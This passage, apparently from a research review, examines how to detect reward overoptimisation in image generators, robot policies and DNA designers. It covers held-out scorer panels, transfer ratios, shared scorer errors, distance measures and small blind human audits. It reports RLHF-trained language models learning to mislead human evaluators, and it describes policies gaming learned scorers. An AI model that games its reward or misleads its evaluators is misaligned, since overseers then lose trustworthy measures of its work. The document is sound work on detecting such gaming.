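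Rocamonde and colleagues said cost made a fuller human study of their humanoid infeasible, so one author did the labelling. Lee, Li and colleagues cited the high cost of collecting human data as a reason to train on scorers. They generated 16 pictures for each of 100,000 prompts, and a research team is unlikely to pay people to rate all 1.6 million.

Of the three studies with human ratings, only the one by Pan and colleagues collected them at every stage. They could do this because they had only 23 essays. Each essay had six versions, and three annotators graded each version, for a total of about 400 gradings per model tested.

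Sometimes a gold metric exists but requires laboratory work. In their DNA experiment, Lee, Kim and colleagues designed enhancers, which are stretches of DNA that increase gene activity. Laboratories had already measured the activity of about 700,000 such sequences in human cells. A newly designed sequence would have to be made and measured in the same way, which is far slower than running a predictor.

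As a substitute, the team split the laboratory data in two and trained a predictor on each part, one to supply the reward and the other only to check the results. Because the predictors were trained on different sequences, random errors in one's training data should not affect the other. But both were fine-tuned from the same pretrained network, Enformer, so they may still make the same errors on unusual sequences.

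### What a second scorer can and cannot reveal

Researchers can still learn a lot from a second scorer if they record its scores throughout training. Lee, Kim and colleagues did this for DDPO, Black and colleagues' method, with the aesthetic predictor as the reward. The last column is an automatic measure of how much the pictures differ from one another.

| DDPO training | Aesthetic score (the reward) | ImageReward | Variety |
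|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5.40 | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| 100 epochs | 6.08 | 0.96 | 0.63 |
| 200 epochs | 6.44 | 0.85 | 0.57 |
| 300 epochs | 6.70 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| 400 epochs | 6.84 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| 500 epochs | 6.82 | −0.44 | 0.44 |

ImageReward rises a little at first and then falls further with every 100 epochs. Part of the fall may be a trade of accuracy to the prompt for beauty rather than overoptimisation, because only ImageReward takes the prompt into account. Such a trade is a less likely explanation for the last 100 epochs, when ImageReward falls by 0.72 and the aesthetic score does not rise.

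The averages also hide large differences between runs. At 400 epochs, the standard deviation of ImageReward across the three seeds was about 1.0, more than three times the average, so one run may have collapsed while another was still doing well.

The DNA results are weaker evidence. A separate classifier predicted whether each sequence was likely to lie in a region of DNA open to the cell's machinery. Sequences from DDPO scored 7.51 for predicted activity but only 0.129 on this check, while those from another method, DRAKES, scored 6.05 and 0.784. Lee, Kim and colleagues interpret DDPO's low score here, too, as a sign of overoptimisation.

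However, the model scored only 0.018 on the check before any training, so DDPO had improved on both measures. The check may have peaked earlier in the run, but we can't tell from the final values. DDPO's result also varied widely across the six seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.266. DRAKES did better on the check, but this difference between methods doesn't show divergence within a run.

Lee, Li and colleagues also report only final values. When they tuned the image generator SDXL on VILA with the standard DPO algorithm, VILA scored the new picture above the original model's in 81.8% of comparisons. VQAscore did so in 46.4%, slightly below an even split. With about 1,600 test prompts and one comparison per prompt, chance alone would move the result by about 2.4 points either way, so the decline is probably real but small. VILA's score doesn't depend on the prompt, so this too could be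 a trade-off.

Another comparison in the same paper used several scorers, but without human judgments their results don't show which of two versions of SDXL people would prefer. One version learned from human choices between pictures, and the other learned from PickScore's choices, using the same prompts. The second version did slightly better on PickScore (22.74 against 22.71) and VILA (6.074 against 6.049), but worse on VQAscore (0.825 against 0.834). The two versions also trained on different pictures.

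### New prompts are not a new scorer

Jia and colleagues tested their generator on prompts unseen in training. Its ImageReward score with two steps was 0.998, compared with 0.781 for the original generator and 0.821 to 0.836 for three rival methods. This is good evidence that the generator had not merely memorised what worked for the training prompts.

The test on new prompts is much weaker evidence about gaming, because ImageReward was both the training target and the measure of success. Suppose ImageReward overrates glossy skin and the generator learned to produce it. The generator would also draw glossy skin for the new prompts, and ImageReward would overrate those pictures too. Catching this error requires a different judge, whatever the prompts are.

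Jia and colleagues' method does contain one real check. They trained the generator on a second network, which learned to predict which of two pictures ImageReward would prefer, rather than directly on ImageReward. The generator could have exploited that network's errors to raise the network's output without raising ImageReward. Since ImageReward did rise, the generator evidently did more than exploit those errors. They also kept retraining the second network on the generator's latest pictures, which should make its errors harder to exploit.

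Other choices made a divergence unlikely to appear in the results. The team tuned every method to limit overoptimisation, partly by looking at the pictures. They then chose which saved version to report by FID, which compares the overall statistics of generated pictures with those of a reference set. This is a sensible way to get a good generator, but it means the team used the check to remove overoptimised versions, and they did not report how many there were or when they first appeared.

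Lee, Kim and colleagues made a similar choice in their main results table, which uses each rival method's last saved version before it collapsed. For DDPO, this was epoch 400, so the table leaves out the worst of the decline. But they also plot the rival methods' scores throughout training, which shows how sharply their scores fell.

Both papers with an explicit divergence found it mainly in someone else's method. In one, DDPO collapsed while the paper's own method reached an aesthetic score of 8.04 and kept ImageReward at 0.95. In the other, DPO did worse on VQAscore, while the method of Lee, Li and colleagues stayed near an even split at 49.6%. These advantages may well be real, but researchers who propose a remedy for overoptimisation have a reason to look for the problem in the methods they hope to replace, and less reason to push their own until it fails.

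### A gold metric with nothing to compare it with

Luo, Zhang and colleagues had reliable numbers from the simulator but did not report the scorer's output beside them. In one test, they removed the task reward and trained only on the reward derived from ViCLIP. The average returns on four humanoid tasks were 7.7, 1.5, 0.8 and 2.6, out of a maximum of 1,000.

This is clearly a failure, but without the ViCLIP-based reward values we can't tell whether it was gaming or signal-limited. The team must have had these values, since the training used them, and we could tell which it was if the paper had reported them in one extra column.

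In the main experiments, the robot trained partly on the task reward, so the return was not an independent measure either. A high return therefore shows that the added score did not interfere with the task, which is a weaker result than success on a measure not used in training. On the stairs task, the return was lower with the video score (209) than without it (283). With three seeds and standard deviations of 166 and 121, that gap could easily be due to chance.

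### How good are the gold metrics?

Simulators record positions almost perfectly, but a person still has to decide which positions count as success. In one of the humanoid tasks, the robot has to sit on a chair that starts in varying places and moves when pushed. The simulator's task reward is high when the robot is close to the chair. Luo, Zhang and colleagues found that this reward was also high when the robot was sitting on the chair's leg, leaning against the chair or slipping off its edge.

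They then compared several signals over 100 attempts at this task. The raw ViCLIP score had a correlation of 0.91 with whether the attempt succeeded but only 0.21 with the task reward, although success and task reward both came from the same simulator. In half of the attempts, the ViCLIP score tended to fall as the task reward rose. ViCLIP would therefore look like an excellent scorer if success were the gold metric but a poor one if the task reward were.

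More worryingly, training a model can make people worse at judging its answers. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, then asked people whether the models' answers were correct. The questions concerned long reading passages and programming problems, and the evaluators had only a few minutes for each answer. People approved more answers from the trained models, but those answers were not correct more often. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% on the reading questions and 18.3% on the programming problems.

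The researchers could see the divergence because they also had the correct answers. If human approval had been the only gold metric, reward and success would have appeared to rise together, and the table would list the study as a case without divergence. The time limit matters, since a programmer with an hour to test the code would catch more errors. But a large rating study can't give each rater an hour, so it has to rely on quick ratings, which are the most likely to miss a divergence.

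How much this weakens the human ratings in the table depends on what people were judging. Raters asked which picture they prefer can't be wrong in the way they can about a sum, because the study is measuring their preference. Raters can also see whether a humanoid is kneeling. Ratings of essays are more doubtful, because confident, polished writing can get a higher mark for depth than its argument deserves.

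Replacing the human grader with a VLM saves money but adds another source of error. In *OSCAR*, a VLM that graded clips for success agreed with people on 78 of 100 clips and missed about a third of the real successes. With only 100 clips, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be between 70% and 86%.

A grader like this can still detect a large improvement if its error rates stay the same. Suppose it misses a third of successes and wrongly passes 10% of failures. If a robot's true success rate rises from 30% to 60%, the measured rate rises from 27% to 44%, which understates the gain but shows the right direction.

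The comparison becomes unreliable if training changes the grader's error rate. Suppose the improved robot now opens the drawer from the side, where its arm blocks the view, and the grader misses two thirds of its successes. The reported success rate falls from 27% to 24% although the true rate has doubled. If the training reward rose at the same time, this would look just like reward gaming. Having people check another 100 clips from the improved robot would expose the mistake and take far less work than having them grade every attempt.

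## What can be measured when there is no gold metric?

A team may have no simulator record, no answer key and no money for thousands of human ratings. It can still score its outputs again with models that played no part in the training. Wan and colleagues propose a way to turn this second scoring into a single number. The team scores the first and last checkpoints with the training scorer and calls the difference $\Delta_{\text{proxy}}$. It then scores the same two checkpoints with a panel of held-out scorers and calls that difference $\Delta_{\text{panel}}$. The transfer ratio is

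$$\frac{\Delta_{\text{panel}}}{\Delta_{\text{proxy}}}.$$

Suppose the training scorer's average rises from 0.50 to 0.90 while the panel's rises from 0.50 to 0.60. Dividing the panel's gain of 0.10 by the training scorer's gain of 0.40 gives a ratio of 0.25, so only a quarter of the apparent gain shows up in the panel's scores. A ratio of one means both scores rose equally, zero means the panel's score did not change, and a negative ratio means it fell while the training score rose.

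Wan and colleagues advise reporting both gains next to the ratio, because the ratio becomes unstable when the training scorer's gain is small. If the training scorer's gain is 0.02 and the panel's is 0.01, the ratio is 0.5. But an error of up to 0.02 in either direction in the panel's gain could put the ratio anywhere from −0.5 to 1.5.

Comparing only two checkpoints can also miss a peak between them. In the example above, suppose the training scorer gave 0.70 halfway through and the panel gave 0.65. The overall ratio is still 0.25, but it was 0.75 for the first half of training and −0.25 for the second, so the team should probably have stopped near the middle.

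### Scores on different scales

The size of the ratio is meaningful only if both scores use the same scale. In the medical experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues, the judge and the panel applied the same rubrics, so their gains were comparable. Image scorers are harder to compare. In the DDPO run that Lee, Kim and colleagues recorded, the aesthetic score rose by 1.42 and ImageReward fell by 1.34. The ratio is −0.94, but only its sign is meaningful because the two scales differ.

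One way to compare gains on different scorers is to divide each gain by the standard deviation of that score among the original model's outputs. *Aligning Few-Step Diffusion Models with Dense Reward Difference Learning* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) reports these standard deviations for 128 pictures from SD-Turbo, an image generator that needs only a few denoising steps. With two steps, the standard deviation was 0.40 for the aesthetic score and 1.03 for ImageReward. A gain of 0.40 is therefore one standard deviation on the aesthetic score but only 0.39 of a standard deviation on ImageReward.

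After this conversion, we should still expect a ratio below one. If the two scores correlate at 0.5 across the original model's outputs, and the relationship is roughly linear, selection error alone would produce a ratio near 0.5, so a ratio far below the correlation needs another explanation.

### Who tests the robot scorers?

The survey by Wan and colleagues covers roughly 150 methods for scoring robots, published up to early July 2026. They found no shared benchmark that measures how easily a policy can exploit each scorer. Claims that a scorer resists gaming come from the people who built it. The survey's accuracy figures and training gains also come from attempts that nobody selected for their ability to fool the scorer.

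The drawer experiments by Luo, Xu and colleagues come fairly close to such a test, but they cover only two published scorers and a few tasks.

Wan and colleagues imagine a benchmark with a fixed set of attempts, which would make scorers easy to compare. But it would probably underestimate the risk of reward gaming, because a policy trained on a new scorer may find a trick that isn't in the set. To partly address this, they recommend deliberately searching for failures that the scorer accepts.

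They also describe a check that doesn't require waiting for a benchmark. At each checkpoint, the team gives the panel the attempts that the training scorer passed and records what share the panel rejects. Each scorer only has to give a pass or a fail, so differences between their scales don't matter. If the panel rejects 10% of the passed attempts early in training and 60% later, the team should look at the rejected attempts. Existing public simulators and training code are enough to run the check.

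According to Wan and colleagues, a policy that has improved will pass both its training scorer and the panel, while one that has only learned to satisfy the training scorer will fail the panel's scoring. They leave out the possibility that a policy exploiting the training scorer could also pass the panel's scoring. The most common check on image generators has the same limitation.

### Checking one image scorer with another

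In *Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tuned Stable Diffusion on one scorer and evaluated the pictures with another, a test they call cross-reward generalization. Their method, TDPO, estimates a reward for every denoising step instead of only scoring the finished picture. They compared it with DDPO and with AlignProp, which, like DRaFT, passes the scorer's gradient back into the generator.

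They plotted the held-out score against the training score instead of training time. This is a good choice because it compares generators that have gained equally on the training scorer. When plotted against time, a slow method can look safe only because its training score has risen little. Overoptimisation appears as a held-out score that falls, or hardly rises, as the training score increases.

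SDPO and VARD also went through similar tests. Zhang, Shen and colleagues designed SDPO for fast generators such as SD-Turbo. *VARD* (Dai, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) trains a second network to predict the final score from a half-finished picture and adds a KL penalty.

| Method | Trained on | Checked with | Models behind the two scorers |
|---|---|---|---|
| TDPO | Aesthetic score | ImageReward | CLIP, BLIP |
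| TDPO | HPSv2 | PickScore | CLIP, CLIP |
| TDPO | PickScore | HPSv2 | CLIP, CLIP |
| SDPO | ImageReward | Aesthetic score | BLIP, CLIP |
| VARD | Aesthetic score | HPSv2 | CLIP, CLIP |
| VARD | PickScore | HPSv2 | CLIP, CLIP |
| VARD | ImageReward | HPSv2 | BLIP, CLIP |

TDPO kept the held-out score higher than DDPO and AlignProp did for all three of its pairs. In the runs on the aesthetic score, it also kept this advantage on eight animals absent from the training prompts and on four harder prompts, such as "a dog on the moon". Increasing DDPO's updates from 2 to 100 per epoch made it learn faster but do worse on the held-out scorers. The paper presents these results as curves and lists the same single random seed for each method, so it's hard to know how much they would vary between runs.

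The pictures make the result more believable. At an aesthetic score of about 7, AlignProp rendered every animal in the same style. DDPO produced photographs with similar sunlight and grassy backgrounds, even when the prompt was "shark" or "fish". TDPO's pictures had more varied styles and backgrounds at the same score.

In the TDPO experiments, Zhang and colleagues also used the held-out scores to compare remedies. They tried resetting different groups of neurons during training in the critic, a small network that is part of their method. Resetting the active neurons kept ImageReward scores higher than a KL penalty did, while resetting the dormant ones made overoptimisation worse, so they kept the version that resets active neurons. Because ImageReward helped them choose that version, it is a slightly less independent check of it. A team that compares dozens of variants this way is also optimising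 the held-out scorer, though much more slowly.

Dai and colleagues saved a checkpoint every 50 steps and scored each checkpoint's images with HPSv2. Generators trained without a KL penalty often ended with much lower HPSv2 scores, especially when the reward was the aesthetic score. Dai and colleagues point out that this reward ignores the prompt and that the training prompts covered only a few dozen animals, so the generator could easily lose the ability to draw other things. VARD had the highest HPSv2 scores but only a modest training reward. Its penalty keeps it close to the original generator, which may account for much of its advantage on HPSv2.

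Their only table of HPSv2 scores comes from a different test, which used new prompts but had HPSv2 as the training reward. VARD raised the score from 0.2695 to 0.3589, but as with Jia and colleagues' ImageReward results, this increase can't show whether the generator gamed the scorer.

For SDPO, Zhang and colleagues trained on ImageReward and checked the results with the aesthetic score. They chose this pair because the two aims might conflict, since only ImageReward takes the prompt into account. Both scores rose when SD-Turbo used two, four or eight denoising steps. With two steps, ImageReward on new prompts rose from 1.10 to 1.56. They interpret these results as a sign of minimal overoptimisation.

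The rise in the aesthetic score is decent evidence that the pictures did not become ugly, but little evidence that they match their prompts. Training on the aesthetic score and checking with ImageReward is therefore a harder test than the reverse. In experiments by Lee, Kim and colleagues, DDPO's ImageReward score collapsed when the model was trained on the aesthetic score.

### When scorers share their errors

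In four of the seven pairs in the table, both scorers are built on a version of CLIP. HPSv2 and PickScore are especially close because, in the TDPO experiments, both were fine-tuned from the same large open version of CLIP, though on different sets of human preferences. The aesthetic predictor can't lower its score for a sixth finger if CLIP's image vector doesn't encode it. Fine-tuning can make HPSv2 or PickScore sensitive to such details, but both start with the same weaknesses.

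A small calculation shows how badly shared errors can mislead. Suppose each scorer's output is the true quality of a picture plus an error:

$$A=Q+E_A,\qquad B=Q+E_B.$$

Suppose the errors of scorers $A$ and $B$, $E_A$ and $E_B$, are equally large on average and have a correlation of $c$. A generator then games $A$, which raises $E_A$ by 0.40 while quality $Q$ stays the same. If the errors keep their usual relationship, $E_B$ rises by $0.40c$. If the errors are unrelated, $B$ stays level and the transfer ratio is zero, as it should be. At $c=0.8$, $B$ rises by 0.32 and the transfer ratio is $0.32/0.40=0.8$, even though no picture has improved.

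The ratio therefore can't be interpreted without some idea of $c$, which a team can estimate roughly from pairs of pictures that people have already compared. Suppose two scorers each pick the wrong picture in 30% of pairs, which is about PickScore's error rate. Both will be wrong in about 9% of pairs if their errors are independent, and in 30% if they always make the same errors.

This somewhat overestimates the shared error, because people's choices are partly random. When a rater picks the worse picture by accident, two good scorers will both seem wrong. Asking several raters about each pair reduces this problem. The pairs should also include pictures from the tuned generator, since scorers that make different mistakes on ordinary pictures may make the same mistake on oversaturated ones.

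Existing results suggest that shared blind spots are common. In the artifact-pair test by Hong and colleagues, for instance, HPSv2, the aesthetic predictor and DeQA were close to chance or worse. This evidence is indirect, because two scorers at chance could be wrong about different pictures.

The best reply to the objection is to make the panel more varied. ImageReward, which is based on BLIP, is a better check on PickScore than HPSv2 is. An object detector that counts the wolves, or a VLM that answers questions about the picture, would add more variety. Different inputs, such as an extra camera or a sensor on the drawer, also help. A trick is then less likely to succeed, because it has to work on very different systems at once. It still could, because models from different companies learn from much of the same web data, and several may prefer long answers or bright colours.

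A panel that scores outputs one at a time would not reveal a loss of variety like the one in Liu and colleagues' run without a KL penalty.

Scorers in a varied panel also disagree more often because they have different aims, not because one of them is wrong. Agreement between very different scorers is therefore fairly good evidence of a real gain, while disagreement is mostly a reason to look at the outputs. Agreement between closely related scorers, such as HPSv2 and PickScore, is weak evidence of a real gain. It is more informative when one rises and the other falls, because both are supposed to predict which picture people prefer, so different aims are a less likely explanation.

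### How far the model has moved

Other measures don't judge quality at all. They compare the tuned model's outputs with those of the original model. For images, the usual one is FID, which passes each picture through a trained network and describes it by a long list of numbers, normally 2,048. It then compares the averages $\mu$ and covariances $\Sigma$ of these numbers in two sets of pictures:

$$\text{FID}=\|\mu_1-\mu_2\|^2+\text{Tr}\big(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\big).$$

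Dai and colleagues calculated FID between the original and tuned generators' pictures for each prompt, then averaged over prompts. A stronger KL penalty kept FID lower but made the reward rise more slowly. Without the penalty, FID climbed with the reward and the pictures lost quality. In one example, a generator trained for 500 steps without the penalty produced noise-like textures in place of animals.

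In those runs, distance and damage occurred together, but a generator can also move away from its old pictures by improving. Stable Diffusion could not draw a dolphin riding a bike until Black and colleagues trained it to. Learning this would increase the FID between its new pictures and its old ones. FID comes closer to measuring realism when the generated pictures are compared with real photographs.

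The KL divergence has the same limitation. Suppose the untrained drawer robot opens the drawer in 5% of its attempts and parks its gripper in front of the camera in another 5%. Training on one reward leaves only the successful attempts, and training on another leaves only the parked ones, with everything else about those attempts unchanged. Each trained robot keeps one twentieth of the old behaviour, so the KL divergence is $\log 20\approx3.0$ whether the robot always succeeds or always cheats.

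A small KL divergence doesn't prove safety either. If the robot already parks in half of its attempts, it can learn to park every time with a divergence of only $\log 2\approx0.7$.

LPIPS measures how different two pictures are by comparing a network's internal features for each. To detect a loss of variety, a team can generate many pictures for one prompt and average the LPIPS distance over all pairs. If that average falls towards zero during training, the generator is collapsing onto one picture, which the scorers may not detect. But some loss of variety can be right, for example if the original generator drew a horse for one "zebra" prompt in three and training removes the horses.

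These measures are also noisy in small samples. Dai and colleagues used 10 random seeds per prompt for the aesthetic runs and 5 for the other two rewards. Ten pictures can vary in at most nine independent directions, far too few to estimate a covariance over 2,048 numbers. Even two batches from the same generator would have an FID well above zero. Measuring that distance first would give a baseline, and only an increase above it would count as movement.

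The distance is most useful for deciding when to examine the outputs. If FID or the KL divergence suddenly climbs faster, or the outputs become less varied, someone should check the outputs from that point in training.

### A small human audit

People can still judge a sample of 100 outputs when 100,000 would be too many. Wan and colleagues recommend measuring the scorer's error on outputs from the first and last checkpoints, using the same labelling procedure for both. Such an audit can focus on outputs that the scorer rated highly, because those are where reward gaming causes harm.

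Suppose a team takes 50 high-scoring attempts from an early checkpoint and 50 from a late one. It mixes them and removes the scores and dates, so the raters don't know which checkpoint an attempt came from. The raters mark each attempt as a success or a failure. If 20 of the 50 late attempts are failures, the false-positive rate among the late checkpoint's high-scoring attempts is 40%. The 95% margin, calculated as for a robot's success rate, is about 14 percentage points either way.

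The significance of the 40% failure rate depends on the rate at the early checkpoint. If 8 of the early 50 were failures, the rate has risen 24 points from 16%, with a margin of error of about 17 points, so the scorer has almost certainly become less reliable. If 14 were failures, the rise is only 12 points with a margin of error of 18, and the audit is inconclusive.

An audit this small is best at finding severe gaming. In the invented example of the robot that learned to park its gripper, 28% of passed attempts were failures before training and 95% were afterwards. Samples of 50 passed attempts would contain about 14 failures before training and 47 after, a difference too large to attribute to chance.

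The simple formula for the margin of error fails when errors are rare. Wan and colleagues mention Provael, a tool that tests whether attacks can push robots into unsafe behaviour. Provael checks its own detector on ordinary attempts, and the detector raised a false alarm in 2 of 50. The formula gives a false-alarm rate of 4% plus or minus 5 points, which includes impossible negative rates. The Wilson interval, a better method, gives about 1% to 13%.

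It's better to choose attempts at random from those above the same cut-off at each checkpoint, such as 0.8, than to take the 50 highest-scoring attempts from each. Taking the top 50 would compare attempts that scored 0.6 early on with attempts that scored 0.95 later.

Random choice also lets the team estimate how often the robot really succeeds. Suppose 20% of early attempts and 90% of late ones score above the cut-off, and 16% and 40% of those, respectively, are false positives. Real successes above the cut-off have then risen from about 17% of all attempts to 54%, so the robot has become much better even though the scorer has become much less reliable. Checking a sample of the low-scoring attempts would show how many successes the scorer misses.

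Keeping raters blind is harder with pictures, because an oversaturated style reveals which checkpoint is later. Raters can still work without knowing whether the team hopes for an improvement. They should also have more than the few minutes per answer that Wen and colleagues' evaluators had. At ten minutes each, 100 outputs take about 17 hours, which most teams can spare for the checkpoints that matter.

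Labels from one checkpoint don't reliably show how accurate the scorer will be on the next. Wan and colleagues describe this problem for conformal prediction, a method that adds a margin of error to a model's output. A team might run the scorer on attempts with known outcomes, find that, say, 90% of its errors are below 0.15, and attach a margin of 0.15 to every later score. That margin covers 90% of errors only while new attempts resemble the ones used to set it, and training the policy on the scorer's output changes the attempts. Even with a fixed policy, the scorer's accuracy can depend on the type of input. In one case in the survey, the same scorer's accuracy differed by eight points between real robot videos and videos from a model that imitates them.

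The survey also covers SureSim, which combines many simulated robot trials with a few real ones and shifts the simulated result by the average difference between them. A team could correct a learned scorer in the same way. Suppose the scorer averages 0.90 over 2,000 attempts. On 50 of them, chosen at random, it averages 0.88, while people count 25 successes, a rate of 0.50. The scorer is too high by 0.38 on those 50, so the corrected success rate for all 2,000 is 0.90 − 0.38 = 0.52.

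This correction works well if the scorer gives higher scores to the attempts that succeeded. The differences between score and label then vary little, and 50 labels are enough to estimate their average closely. But if the robot has learned a trick that scores 0.9 whether or not the drawer opens, the differences vary as much as success itself. The margin of error on the corrected rate is then about 14 points, the same as the 50 human labels would give without the other 1,950 scores.
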